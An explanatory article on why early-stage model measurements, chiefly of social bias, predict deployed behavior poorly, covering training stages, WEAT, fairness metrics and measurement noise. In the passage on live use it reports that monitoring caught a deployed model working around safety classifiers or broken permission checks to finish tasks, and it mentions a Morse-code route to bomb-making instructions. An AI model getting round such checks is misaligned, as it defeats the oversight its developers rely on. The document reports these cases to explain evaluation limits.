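# Why upstream model measurements often fail to predict downstream deployed behavior

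## How a model gets from pretraining to deployment, and where it is measured

A large language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict text and then train further to work as an assistant, a classifier or an agent. During training they save copies of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), called checkpoints, and test many of them long before release. An upstream measurement is a score taken before the model's training or adaptation is finished. It may come from the model's internal representations of words, from a base model (one that has only learned to predict text), or from any checkpoint that will be trained or adapted further. Downstream behavior is what the adapted model does in its task or in real use.

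Developers want to use the early score to predict later behavior. Fairness researchers have repeatedly tested whether this works for social bias. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) summarizes that work as largely finding early measures to be of little use for judging bias downstream. The same doubt applies to safety tests on base models and other early checkpoints. Knowing what happens to a model between the first measurement and the last helps show where early scores could stop predicting later behavior.

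### The training stages

Few developers publish what happens between stages. The Allen Institute for AI released the data, checkpoints and test scores for each step of training its Olmo 3 models, which have 7 and 32 billion parameters (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). The models are small by the standards of late 2026, but the recipe is still typical.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model processes nearly 6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, academic papers and code. At each position, training raises the probability the model gives to the token that comes next. The resulting model predicts text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. At this stage, researchers can already examine the geometry of its representations, measure the probabilities it assigns to particular words, and give it benchmark questions as text to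 complete. Small models often score no better than chance on math, code and multiple-choice tests, so for those tests Ettinger and colleagues instead tracked the number of bits per byte the model needs to encode the correct answer, which improves before accuracy rises above chance.

The next stage is midtraining, a shorter run on selected or specialized text. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and fine-tuning, intermediate in length, that mixes specialized data with general text. Even a short run can have a large effect. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, 100 billion tokens of midtraining, under 2% of what the model had already processed, raised the average math score from 23.5 to 59.8. A further stage, meant only to let the model handle longer documents, lowered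 it to 54.4.

The midtraining mix also contained instructions with answers and worked-out reasoning to prepare the model for later stages. So a modern base model has usually seen a good deal of assistant-like text. To choose the mix, the developers looked at base scores, but they also gave candidate checkpoints a quick round of instruction training and tested them again to verify that the gains carried over.

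Everything after the base model is post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on examples of the desired output. SFT for the 32-billion-parameter "Think" model, a version that writes out its reasoning before it answers, used about 2.25 million examples. Most were math and code, and roughly 86,000 concerned safety. After SFT, the model reliably answers prompts instead of just continuing the text, and testers can measure refusals, tone and how well it follows instructions.

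The next stage is preference optimization, here direct preference optimization (DPO). The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, and training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The benefit comes from the contrast between the two answers. Ettinger and colleagues found that more SFT on answers from another model, Qwen3 32B, made their model worse, while DPO on the same answers paired with poorer ones made it better.

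In reinforcement learning (RL) the model produces its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. A program can check some of them, such as a math result or code that has to pass tests; for open-ended chat, another model does the grading. The scores of the 32-billion-parameter model after each stage did not move together:

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RL | After longer RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
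| MMLU (knowledge) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

Knowledge scores barely changed, while the chat score rose by more than nine points and then lost the entire gain. Most of the safety gain came during the extra RL run, so the DPO checkpoint's safety score was 18 points lower than that of the model the institute released. All of post-training before that extra run took about 9 of the project's 56 days.

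The stages have a conventional order, but developers vary it. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, follow the same sequence as Olmo 3 and release a checkpoint for every step. But *Represented but misread* (2026), which compares open models stage by stage, lists Apertus 1.5, whose developers ran RL before DPO. It also lists three separate lines of post-training that start from the same 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base, one of which skips SFT. A score on that base model is upstream of all three, so it cannot by itself be used to distinguish them.

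### Prompts, tools and live use

A model's behavior can still be adapted after its weights are final. A system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation, changes how the model behaves. So does the scaffold, the program around the model that controls its tools, memory and retries after an error. Filters may also block some requests or answers.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two products, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, that share identical weights. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block some tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while vetted users get Mythos, which has looser safeguards. No measurement of the weights could distinguish the two, though their users will see different behavior. Anthropic also found that the safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat service, improved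 the model's handling of harmful requests.

The last place to measure a model is in live use. Monitoring inside Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a user's task, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. At that rate, a test of a thousand prompts would most likely find no cases, even on the final model.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic measures

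"Upstream" and "downstream" describe when a measurement happens, while "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" describe what is measured. The meanings of the latter two terms have changed over time.

Lum and colleagues trace how the meanings of "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" metrics have changed. In the 2010s, language systems often started from word embeddings, fixed lists of numbers that place each word at a point in space. At the time, intrinsic metrics measured only the geometry of these embeddings. The Word Embedding Association Test, for instance, compares the angles between words such as "he" and "she" and words from a domain such as occupations. Extrinsic metrics evaluated an application built on the embeddings, such as a hate-speech detector, by comparing its results for different groups.

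Large language models blurred this distinction, because the numbers that represent a word now change with its context and the model can perform a task, predicting words, without further training. Researchers began to call a metric intrinsic if it compared word probabilities. The CrowS-Pairs benchmark, for example, checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to the word "alcoholics" in a sentence about people in trailer parks than in one about people in mansions. Later, as fine-tuning spread, some authors used "intrinsic" for any measurement taken before it. By that usage, even BBQ, a question-answering test for stereotypes that researchers had considered extrinsic, is intrinsic if they run it before fine-tuning.

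Lum and colleagues doubt that intrinsic and extrinsic measurements can be clearly separated at all. For example, a test could read the probabilities of male and female words after "Sailor is" directly from the model, or it could have the model complete the phrase thousands of times and count the words. Both methods give the same information, yet the first looks intrinsic and the second extrinsic. They add that many current systems are only prompted for their task, never fine-tuned for it, so "before fine-tuning" has no clear meaning.

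The most useful convention separates what a metric measures from when it is taken. An intrinsic metric measures representations or word probabilities, separately from any application, while an extrinsic metric measures how a system's results in a task differ between groups. Either can be taken early or late. When an intrinsic score from a base model fails to match an extrinsic score from a product, both the model and the kind of metric have changed.

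### Capability and propensity

Safety researchers distinguish a model's capabilities from its propensities. A capability is what a model can do when someone prompts it well or trains it for the task, a process called elicitation. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed whenever it "tried". A propensity is what the model tends to do when it could do several things.

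Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the difference into mathematics. With a capability, more is never worse. If θ is the model's level, b the difficulty of a task and a the steepness of the curve, the chance of success is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

which only rises with θ. With a propensity there can be too much as well as too little, so the task has a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂, and the chance of success is a hill between them:

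P = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)),

where A scales the peak to 1. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of one half, and $500 with a probability of 1%. The middle option is worth most on average ($15, against $10 and $5). A reckless system misses it and so does a timid one, however well both can multiply. In their experiments, capabilities and propensities together predicted results better than either did alone.

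The distinction between capability and propensity matters for upstream testing because the two can change independently. The Olmo 3 scores hint at this. Knowledge, a capability, stayed flat through post-training, while the safety score, which depends heavily on what the model is inclined to refuse, rose by 19 points. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) notes that the EU's Code of Practice for AI suggests taking propensities into account.

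### The bias transfer hypothesis

The best-known claim linking upstream to downstream is the bias transfer hypothesis, named by Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. It holds that stereotypes a model learns in pretraining persist through fine-tuning and cause harm in its later tasks. The strong form predicts that upstream bias explains more of the downstream disparity than bias in the fine-tuning data does. The weak form holds only that the pretrained model mostly determines the downstream harms. If either form is right, developers should focus on reducing bias in the base model. After testing the hypothesis on two classifiers, Steed and colleagues concluded that the effort should instead go into the fine-tuning data and the context of use.

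*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz et al., 2025) extended the bias transfer hypothesis to any kind of adaptation, including prompting. It also warns that "transfer" sounds causal, whereas most studies only report a correlation. Web text and fine-tuning data share many stereotypes, so upstream and downstream bias can correlate even if one did not cause the other.

A correlation coefficient is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, where 0 means no such pattern. It does not depend on their overall level, so if every score fell by half, the correlation between the old and new scores would still be 1. Sivakumar and colleagues count 0.7 and above as strong, and 0.4 to 0.7 as moderate.

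### Four meanings of "predict"

Much of the disagreement over whether upstream scores predict downstream behavior comes from the verb, which covers at least four different jobs.

Developers and buyers use upstream measurements to make several kinds of prediction. One is how models will rank against each other, which helps them pick the better one. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) defines predictive validity as the correlation between a system's rank in the test and its rank outside it. Another is where problems will occur, such as which occupations, groups or topics the model will treat badly. A third is how often something will happen, such as the share of harmful requests that a product will fulfil. The most demanding is the worst case, which requires showing that some behavior will not occur or will stay below a ceiling. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*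 (2025), a statement of research goals, says current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful behavior. It mentions a system that was found only after release to consistently give bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code.

A method that predicts how systems rank may not predict their scores as well. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, tried to predict agents' full results on eight benchmarks from a subset of the tasks. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings stayed between 0.90 and 0.96 across five setups, but the R² of the predicted scores fell from 0.90 in the most favorable setup to 0.54 in the least. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than predicting the average score for every agent. These were finished agents on familiar benchmarks, so the predictions had a much smaller gap to cover than predictions from a base model to a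 product.

The study by Sivakumar and colleagues offers a small example closer to the subject. They gave four models sentences with two occupations and a pronoun, and recorded how much the pronoun's gender changed the rate at which a model picked each occupation. Averaged over 40 occupations, regardless of direction, this gives one bias figure per model, in percent. They computed it first from word probabilities and then from the answers the models gave after a few solved examples in the prompt, with the weights unchanged:

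| Model | Bias in word probabilities | Bias in prompted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 21.96 | 11.18 |
| Falcon 40B | 29.46 | 27.07 |
| Mistral 3 7B | 34.06 | 29.15 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36.87 | 25.72 |

The word probabilities predicted very well which occupations would lean male or female after prompting, with a correlation across occupations of at least 0.94 within every model. They did not predict the rate of bias, which halved in Llama 3 70B but hardly changed in Falcon, so no fixed reduction would have fitted both. They predicted the models' ranking only partly, though four models are too few to settle much. Llama 3 70B stayed the least biased, but Llama 3 8B went from most biased to second least biased. Bias on some types of sentence can also be much higher than a model's average. Llama 3 70B's 11.18 is the average of 2.77 on sentences whose grammar settles who the pronoun refers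 to and 19.58 on sentences where it could be either person.

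## Comparing bias in embeddings with bias in applications

Doubts about upstream scores began with word embeddings. By 2020, about a third of research papers on bias in language technology dealt with embeddings, and researchers had published many methods for making them less stereotyped. These methods rest on the assumption that fairer embeddings make applications fairer. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) found no research confirming this assumption, so they tested it themselves in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*.

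The question comes from that study and its successors, up to 2024. They used static word embeddings or language models with at most 2.7 billion parameters, none trained as an assistant, so their numbers can't be used to estimate the size of the gap in current models. The explanations they tested are still in use.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

The standard measure of bias in embeddings is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). It adapts a psychology experiment, the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words into paired categories as fast as they can. They are quicker when a pairing fits their associations, such as flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) replaced reaction times with the closeness of word vectors, measured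 by the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

The test takes four lists of words. X and Y hold the target words, such as two groups of occupations, and A and B hold the attribute words, such as male and female terms. Each target word w has an association score:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

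A positive score means that the word lies closer to A. Both terms are averages over a whole list, so one unusually close word cannot settle the score by itself. The effect size d then compares the two groups of target words:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

An invented example shows the arithmetic in two dimensions, though real embeddings have around 300. The only attribute words are "he", with the vector (1, 0), and "she", with the vector (0, 1). The four occupations have vectors of length 1, so each one's cosines with "he" and "she" are its first and second coordinates.

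| Target word | Vector | Association with "he" over "she" |
|---|---|---|
| programmer (X) | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.68 |
| engineer (X) | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.20 |
| librarian (Y) | (0.60, 0.80) | −0.20 |
| nurse (Y) | (0.28, 0.96) | −0.68 |

The mean is 0.44 for X and −0.44 for Y, a difference of 0.88. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.50, so the effect size d is 1.76. This is close to the maximum possible value of 2, which Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) note in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, an early draft of the same work.

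Because the effect size d divides the difference between the groups by the standard deviation, it measures how cleanly the two groups of words separate and can miss a change in how strongly gendered they are. Suppose the four occupations also had a large third coordinate unrelated to gender, so that every association shrank to a tenth of its size. The difference between the groups and the standard deviation would both shrink to a tenth, and d would still be 1.76. An application built on the embedding may well respond to how strong the associations are.

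WEAT works well as a description of text. Caliskan and colleagues applied it to a ready-made embedding built from 840 billion tokens of web text and reproduced every human bias they tried. Male names lay closer to career words and female names to family words, with an effect size of 1.81. Names common among white Americans lay closer to pleasant words than names common among Black Americans did (1.41). In a related test, the gender association of 50 occupation words correlated at 0.90 with the share of women in those jobs in the United States. Caliskan and colleagues warned that a résumé-screening system might absorb such stereotypes, but they did not measure bias in one.

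Other researchers then began using WEAT to predict bias. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues call this step "a somewhat muddy logical journey", and they counted 34 papers in the main conferences that had used WEAT or its sentence-level version since January 2020.

### Measuring bias in an application

In these studies the application is usually a classifier, and two definitions of fairness supply the extrinsic metrics.

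Equality of opportunity concerns the people or cases that deserve a positive decision. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, illustrate it with loans: among people who would pay a loan back, each group should have the same chance of getting one. If Y is the true outcome, Ŷ the prediction and A the group, it requires

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1).

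This probability is the true positive rate, or recall. Predictive parity starts from the decision instead. Of the cases the system marks positive, the same share should be truly positive in each group:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 1).

A system's precision is the share of the items it flags that are flagged correctly. A hate-speech detector with low recall on tweets aimed at women misses much of the abuse in them, while if its precision is low, many of the tweets it flags are harmless.

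A system can pass both tests and still treat groups differently. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, studied a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and derived how the error rates depend on each other. If p is the share of a group that truly reoffends,

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall.

In the Florida data behind that study, p was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Suppose a tool had a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.6 for both groups. By the formula, it would wrongly mark as high-risk 42% of the Black defendants who do not reoffend, compared with 26% of the white defendants who do not. "Downstream bias" therefore covers several quantities that can vary separately, and an upstream score that tracks one of them may not track another.

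### Embeddings pushed toward and away from bias

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained an embedding and measured its WEAT score. They then trained an application on top of it, with the word vectors held fixed, and measured the application's gaps in precision and recall. They repeated both measurements with more and less stereotyped versions of the embedding, which gave them enough points to compute a correlation between WEAT and each gap. If WEAT could serve as a general guide to bias in applications, every combination of task, language and embedding should have shown a clear positive correlation.

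They altered the embeddings in two ways, matching the options developers have. A company that trains its own embedding can change the text beforehand. Removing some sentences like "She was a talented housekeeper" weakens the stereotype, and removing sentences like "She was a talented analyst" strengthens it. The researchers removed less than 5% of the text this way. A company that downloads a finished embedding can only move the vectors, so the researchers also used Attract-Repel, an algorithm that pulls chosen pairs of words together and pushes others apart. They avoided the popular methods that delete a "gender direction" from an embedding. Those methods leave each word among the same neighbors, so WEAT scores could improve without any real change that would affect an application.

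The experiments covered two kinds of embedding, word2vec and fastText. Word2vec learns one vector per word, while fastText also uses vectors for the pieces of a word, so its vector for "childish" depends partly on "child", "ish" and shorter strings of letters.

The team used two tasks. The first, in English only, was coreference resolution, which means working out whom a pronoun refers to. Its test set, WinoBias, pairs sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" with versions in which the pronoun has the other gender. The gap is the difference in performance between the stereotypical and anti-stereotypical versions. The second task was detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. For English, the gap compared tweets aimed at men and at women, and the team labeled the targets of ten thousand test tweets by hand. For Spanish, they looked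 separately at hate speech against women and against migrants.

Spanish also required a new WEAT. In the existing translation, nearly all the nouns for science and art were grammatically feminine, and words that share a grammatical gender lie closer together regardless of meaning. The team balanced the lists by adding masculine and feminine forms of the same words. No test existed for bias against migrants, so the team wrote one from lists of first names.

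| Task | word2vec | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| English coreference, gender | moderate positive correlation for precision and recall | none |
| English hate speech, gender | none overall | none overall |
| Spanish hate speech, gender | none | moderate negative for precision |
| Spanish hate speech, migrants | negative for precision in some conditions | positive for recall, only when the training text was altered |

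No pattern held across the tasks, and usually none held within a single task. English hate speech detection showed no overall correlation between WEAT and the recall gap, because two groups of embeddings had opposite results. The correlation was moderately positive among embeddings whose vectors the researchers had moved, and moderately negative among those whose training text they had changed. A developer who improved the WEAT score by editing the training text would, on average, have widened the recall gap.

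The choice of embedding algorithm could reverse the bias even when the vectors were unmodified. With fastText vectors, the English detector was 10 points more precise on hate speech aimed at men than on hate speech aimed at women, but with word2vec vectors trained on the same tweets, it was 4 points less precise.

The experiment covers only classifiers, which can show unequal performance but not a demeaning portrayal in generated text, and its Spanish results rest on fewer data points. But the setup favored WEAT, because the researchers deliberately varied the bias it measures, used simple embeddings, and kept the vectors fixed while training the application. They concluded that developers should either search for a combination of word lists, embedding and task in which WEAT is predictive, or test the application itself, and that the search might take at least as much work as the testing.

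### The same comparison on language models

Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, repeated the comparison on 19 language models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. This time, the researchers relied on existing differences between the models instead of altering them.

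They used two intrinsic metrics for sentiment. CEAT adapts WEAT to vectors taken from sentences. ILPS measures how much naming a group raises the probability of a given word, such as "happy" in a sentence that begins "The woman is". For the downstream metrics, they fine-tuned the models to detect toxic comments and hate speech. They also had the generative models complete sentences taken from Wikipedia, and used other classifiers to score the completions for toxicity and sentiment. For each metric, they computed how much a model's score varied between groups, separately for gender, race and religion. A lower number means a fairer model.

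The 24 correlations ranged from −0.58 to 0.73. Eleven were positive and 13 negative, and few of the positive ones were statistically significant. ILPS correlated with bias in hate-speech detection at 0.73 for race but −0.38 for religion. StereoSet tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its opposite. None of the five correlations between StereoSet results and either the stereotypes in generated text or the regard for each group in that text was significant.

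A natural explanation is that fine-tuning changes the model between the two measurements. Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022) could check this in *Debiasing isn't enough!* because they took the intrinsic scores both before and after fine-tuning. They used seven models that predict hidden words in a sentence, plus three versions of each trained to be less biased, 28 in all. Their three intrinsic metrics compared the probabilities of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences. The three downstream tasks were guessing a person's occupation from a biography, rating how similar two sentences are, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

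They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two metrics rank every pair of models in the same order and 0 if they agree on half the pairs. Before fine-tuning, two of the nine values of τ were significant, the higher being 0.53. That value fell to 0.38 after fine-tuning, meaning the two metrics agreed on about 69% of pairs, and it was the only one still significant. Three of the nine values improved, but none reached significance.

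Even when both scores came from the fine-tuned model, they mostly did not match, so a change of weights cannot be the whole explanation. However, fine-tuning trained these models only on the task, so the probabilities they gave to words afterward may have lost some of their meaning.

*Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2021) did find strong correlations when it compared intrinsic metrics with gender gaps in the occupation task on five models. A variant of WEAT that uses the target word's own vector correlated strongly with the gaps, while CrowS-Pairs, a set of paired sentences like StereoSet, correlated less. Five models are very few for a correlation, but the study also suggests why results differ so much. To get a word's vector from such a model, researchers must put the word into a sentence, usually one meant to add no meaning of its own. Delobelle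 and colleagues used several of these sentences to score 20 random groups of professions, and the scores from some sentences correlated only weakly with each other. The scores from "There is the ..." and "The ... is there", which contain the same words, had a slight negative correlation.

The discrepancy shrank when the word's own vector was used instead of a vector for the whole sentence. An intrinsic metric that depends this much on a filler phrase cannot correlate reliably with any other measure, regardless of how the model later behaves.

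### Matching what the two metrics measure

In most of these comparisons, the paired metrics measured different biases. For example, Cao and colleagues compared CEAT, which contrasts pleasant and unpleasant words, with the detection of toxic comments. A model could link a religion with sadness without linking it with insults. If such mismatches caused the weak correlations, matching the metrics should produce stronger ones.

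Cao and colleagues tried this first. They picked 20 toxic and 20 non-toxic words by hand from a large set of labeled comments and recomputed CEAT using those words in place of the pleasant and unpleasant ones. The table gives each correlation with the original words and then with the toxicity words.

| Downstream bias | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic comments | −0.12 → 0.04 | −0.06 → 0.08 | 0.28 → 0.42 |
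| Detecting hate speech | −0.12 → 0.17 | −0.05 → 0.49 | 0.23 → 0.43 |
| Toxicity of generated text | 0.21 → 0.91 | 0.41 → 0.41 | 0.19 → 0.56 |
| Sentiment of generated text | −0.03 → −0.46 | 0.67 → −0.18 | −0.42 → 0.38 |

Eight of the nine correlations with toxicity measures rose and one stayed the same. The last row serves as a check, using sentiment, which the original words measured. For gender and race, the correlation with sentiment fell when the toxicity words replaced the original ones. One would expect both changes if mismatch matters.

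The correlations improved less than the 0.91 suggests. It is the only very high value, and it is based on at most 12 models, because the others were unsuited to generating text. The toxicity words came from the data for the comment-detection task, yet the correlations in that task's row rose by only about 0.15 in each column. Most of the correlations were still not significant.

Matching helped even less for stereotypes. Cao and colleagues restricted both metrics to the same four racial groups and, separately, had the models continue sentences from StereoSet instead of Wikipedia. The correlations rose a little but were still statistically indistinguishable from zero (p-values between 0.56 and 0.98).

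The downstream score also depended on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. No test of the model's representations would be affected by it. The researchers had GPT-2 complete five prompts a hundred times each at two temperatures. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.0 increased the share of sentences with negative sentiment from 4.6% to 15.6%.

*Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (Katô and Miyao, 2024) tested matching more thoroughly, revisiting the English experiments of Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had considered WinoBias about as close a match for WEAT as possible, since both use career words. Katô and Miyao disagreed because one of the WEAT lists contrasts math with the arts, and a stereotype about school subjects is different from one about physicians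 and secretaries.

They therefore took the words from the downstream tests. For coreference, these were the occupations in WinoBias and the pronouns "he", "him", "she" and "her". For hate speech, they used a statistic to find the words most typical of hateful tweets and of each group's tweets, then chose among those words by hand. They also added a comparison between tweets in white-sounding and African-American-sounding English. They used 45 embeddings with different levels of bias, which gave them more than twice as many data points as the earlier studies. The ranges below cover word2vec and fastText and three measures of performance: precision, recall and F1, which combines the two.

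| Downstream gap | Standard WEAT words | Matched words |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, gender | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.17 to 0.08 | −0.23 to 0.24 |

The change is large for coreference, and it also holds for fastText, for which Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had found no correlation. With the standard words, Katô and Miyao did not reproduce even the moderate correlation that the earlier team had found for word2vec. With the matched words, a second intrinsic metric, which trains a small classifier on the word vectors, reached correlations of 0.56 to 0.67.

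Some of the improvement may come from the study's design. Katô and Miyao used the matched words, along with their nearest neighbors, both to raise or lower the embeddings' bias and to measure it. They moved "physician" toward or away from "he", which changed both the WEAT and WinoBias results. Embeddings that differ for ordinary reasons, such as being trained on different text, also vary in many other ways, so the correlation among them could be weaker.

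For hate speech, matching barely helped. Katô and Miyao reasoned that if an embedding places one group's words nearer to hateful ones, the detector will flag more of that group's tweets. It will catch more of the real hate speech, so recall rises, but also flag more harmless tweets, so precision falls. The precision and recall gaps should therefore move in opposite directions, and F1 should hardly change. For the matched WEAT scores, all eight correlations with precision and recall have the predicted sign, but only one, 0.33, is statistically distinguishable from zero. The embedding's bias may affect the detector, but too weakly to predict much about its behavior.

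Katô and Miyao suggest that the reason is the nature of the tasks. To resolve a pronoun in WinoBias, a system has to connect a word like "he" with a word like "physician", which is very nearly the association that WEAT measures. A hate-speech detector has to judge a whole tweet, and a hateful word does not always make a tweet hateful. They did not test this explanation, and with only two tasks it is hard to distinguish from others.

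The text used to measure bias can matter as much as the choice of words. In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) studied classifiers that predict occupations from biographies, trained on differently balanced or censored versions of the data. Their intrinsic metric measured how easily a second program could extract a person's gender from the model's internal representations. When they computed it on the biographies used to test the classifiers, it explained over half of the variation in one downstream measure of bias (r² = 0.567, a correlation of about 0.75). When they applied the same method to the same classifiers using sentences from WinoBias, which also concerns gender and occupations, r² was only 0.025.

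Mismatched text can also distort the downstream score. In the biographies, over 90% of nurses are women, and other jobs are similarly lopsided. Orgad and Belinkov tested one classifier on the original data and on versions with equal numbers of men and women in each job. On the original data, the precision gap for a job correlated at 0.71 with the share of women in it. On the balanced versions, the correlation was −0.80 or −0.89. It changed because precision depends on how common the true cases are in each group, as Chouldechova's formula implies. The correlation for recall hardly changed. Before asking whether an upstream score predicts the precision gap, researchers would have to decide whether to measure that gap on the original or balanced data.

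Matching improves prediction considerably when the task depends on the association that the intrinsic metric measures, as in coreference. It helps little in hate-speech detection, and in Cao and colleagues' comparison it did not make stereotypes in generated text any easier to predict. Small samples, noisy tests and the data used for fine-tuning could explain some of the remaining mismatch between intrinsic and downstream measurements.

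Although the correlation in Katô and Miyao's coreference experiment was strong, an embedding with a matched WEAT score of zero, which suggests no bias, still produced a gap of about 0.1 in F1. They advise against using WEAT as a substitute for the downstream test. Substituting it would also save little work, since they had to take their matched words from the downstream test data, and a developer who has those data can usually test the application directly.

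## How sample size, noise and the unit of comparison change the correlation

Mismatched metrics explain only part of the weak correlations between upstream and downstream bias. Most of the studies compared few models and used tests whose scores change with the wording of a sentence or the random seed of a training run, so even a good upstream measurement can appear not to predict downstream bias. A correlation can also make upstream measurements seem more predictive than they are, if it is calculated across occupations within one model and readers take it as a comparison between models.

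### Noise in the scores

A score's reliability is the share of the differences between models that would reappear if researchers repeated the measurement, for example with another seed or another wording. If V is the variance of the models' true scores and N the variance of the noise,

reliability = V / (V + N).

Noise in either score pulls the correlation between them toward zero. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real*, give the standard formula, which Charles Spearman published in 1904. It assumes that the errors in the two scores are independent:

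observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score 1 × reliability of score 2)

Suppose the true correlation is 0.7 and the two measurements have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6. The observed correlation is then 0.7 × √0.3, or about 0.38, so a strong relationship looks weak. Reliabilities this low do occur. When Li and Ni measured how hard individual test questions were for a language model, a single prompt format gave a reliability of at most 0.65 for every model they tried.

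Repeating each test and averaging the results makes the measurements more reliable. If one measurement has reliability ρ, the average of K measurements has reliability Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ). With five runs of each test, the reliabilities in the example rise to 0.83 and 0.88, and the observed correlation rises to 0.60.

Reliability also depends on how much the compared models differ. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5 points and the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 10, the reliability is 100/125, or 0.8. If the models are more similar and their true scores have a standard deviation of 5, the same test has a reliability of only 0.5. *Signal and Noise* (2025) found this pattern in capability benchmarks. It used the ranking of small models (60 to 750 million parameters) to predict the ranking of models with a billion parameters. The accuracy of these predictions had a correlation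 of 0.79 with the benchmark's ratio of spread to noise, while neither the spread nor the noise mattered on its own.

Running Spearman's formula backward, by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the estimated reliabilities, can give impossible correlations. Li and Ni applied this correction to two scores for how difficult training images are, with two training seeds per score. In 70 of 100 image classes the corrected correlation was beyond 1 or −1, and the largest was about 24,000. An estimated reliability can fall close to zero by chance, and dividing by it can then make the result arbitrarily large. The errors were also not independent, because scores from the same training run shared some of that run's noise, which raises a correlation instead of lowering it.

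### Templates and random seeds

Many bias tests use templates, which are sentences with a slot for a group or an occupation. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, reworded templates from earlier studies by hand while keeping their meaning. Across four tasks, the resulting changes in measured bias ranged from an 81% reduction to a 162% increase.

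Newer models are still sensitive to wording. *BiAxisBias* (2026) tested eight models on five equivalent wordings of a question, and each model's bias score varied by between 5 and 14 percentage points. The models' ranking changed much less. For four of the five wordings, the ranking had a Kendall's τ of at least 0.93 with the overall ranking. A wording that raises every model's score by a similar amount makes predictions of how often biased answers will occur inaccurate, but it barely affects predictions of which model is less biased.

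Other changes to a prompt do reverse rankings. On a set of school science questions, Li and Ni found that Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points when the prompt had no solved examples, but trailed it by 16.6 points when the prompt had two. Averaging the two results would put Qwen ahead and hide the reversal. Li and Ni therefore average only over details that researchers would not report with a result, such as the order of the answer options, and compare models separately for each number of examples.

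Random seeds affect bias scores at several points:

- **Generating answers.** *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026) ran a Filipino stereotype test repeatedly on the same models and got varying scores. On one question about gay people's interests, two runs of a single model gave an outlying score of −1.00.
- **Fine-tuning.** *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) trained models on the same instructions with three seeds and measured cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in judgment. The scores varied moderately, but their average over seeds correlated strongly with the scores of the original fine-tuned model.
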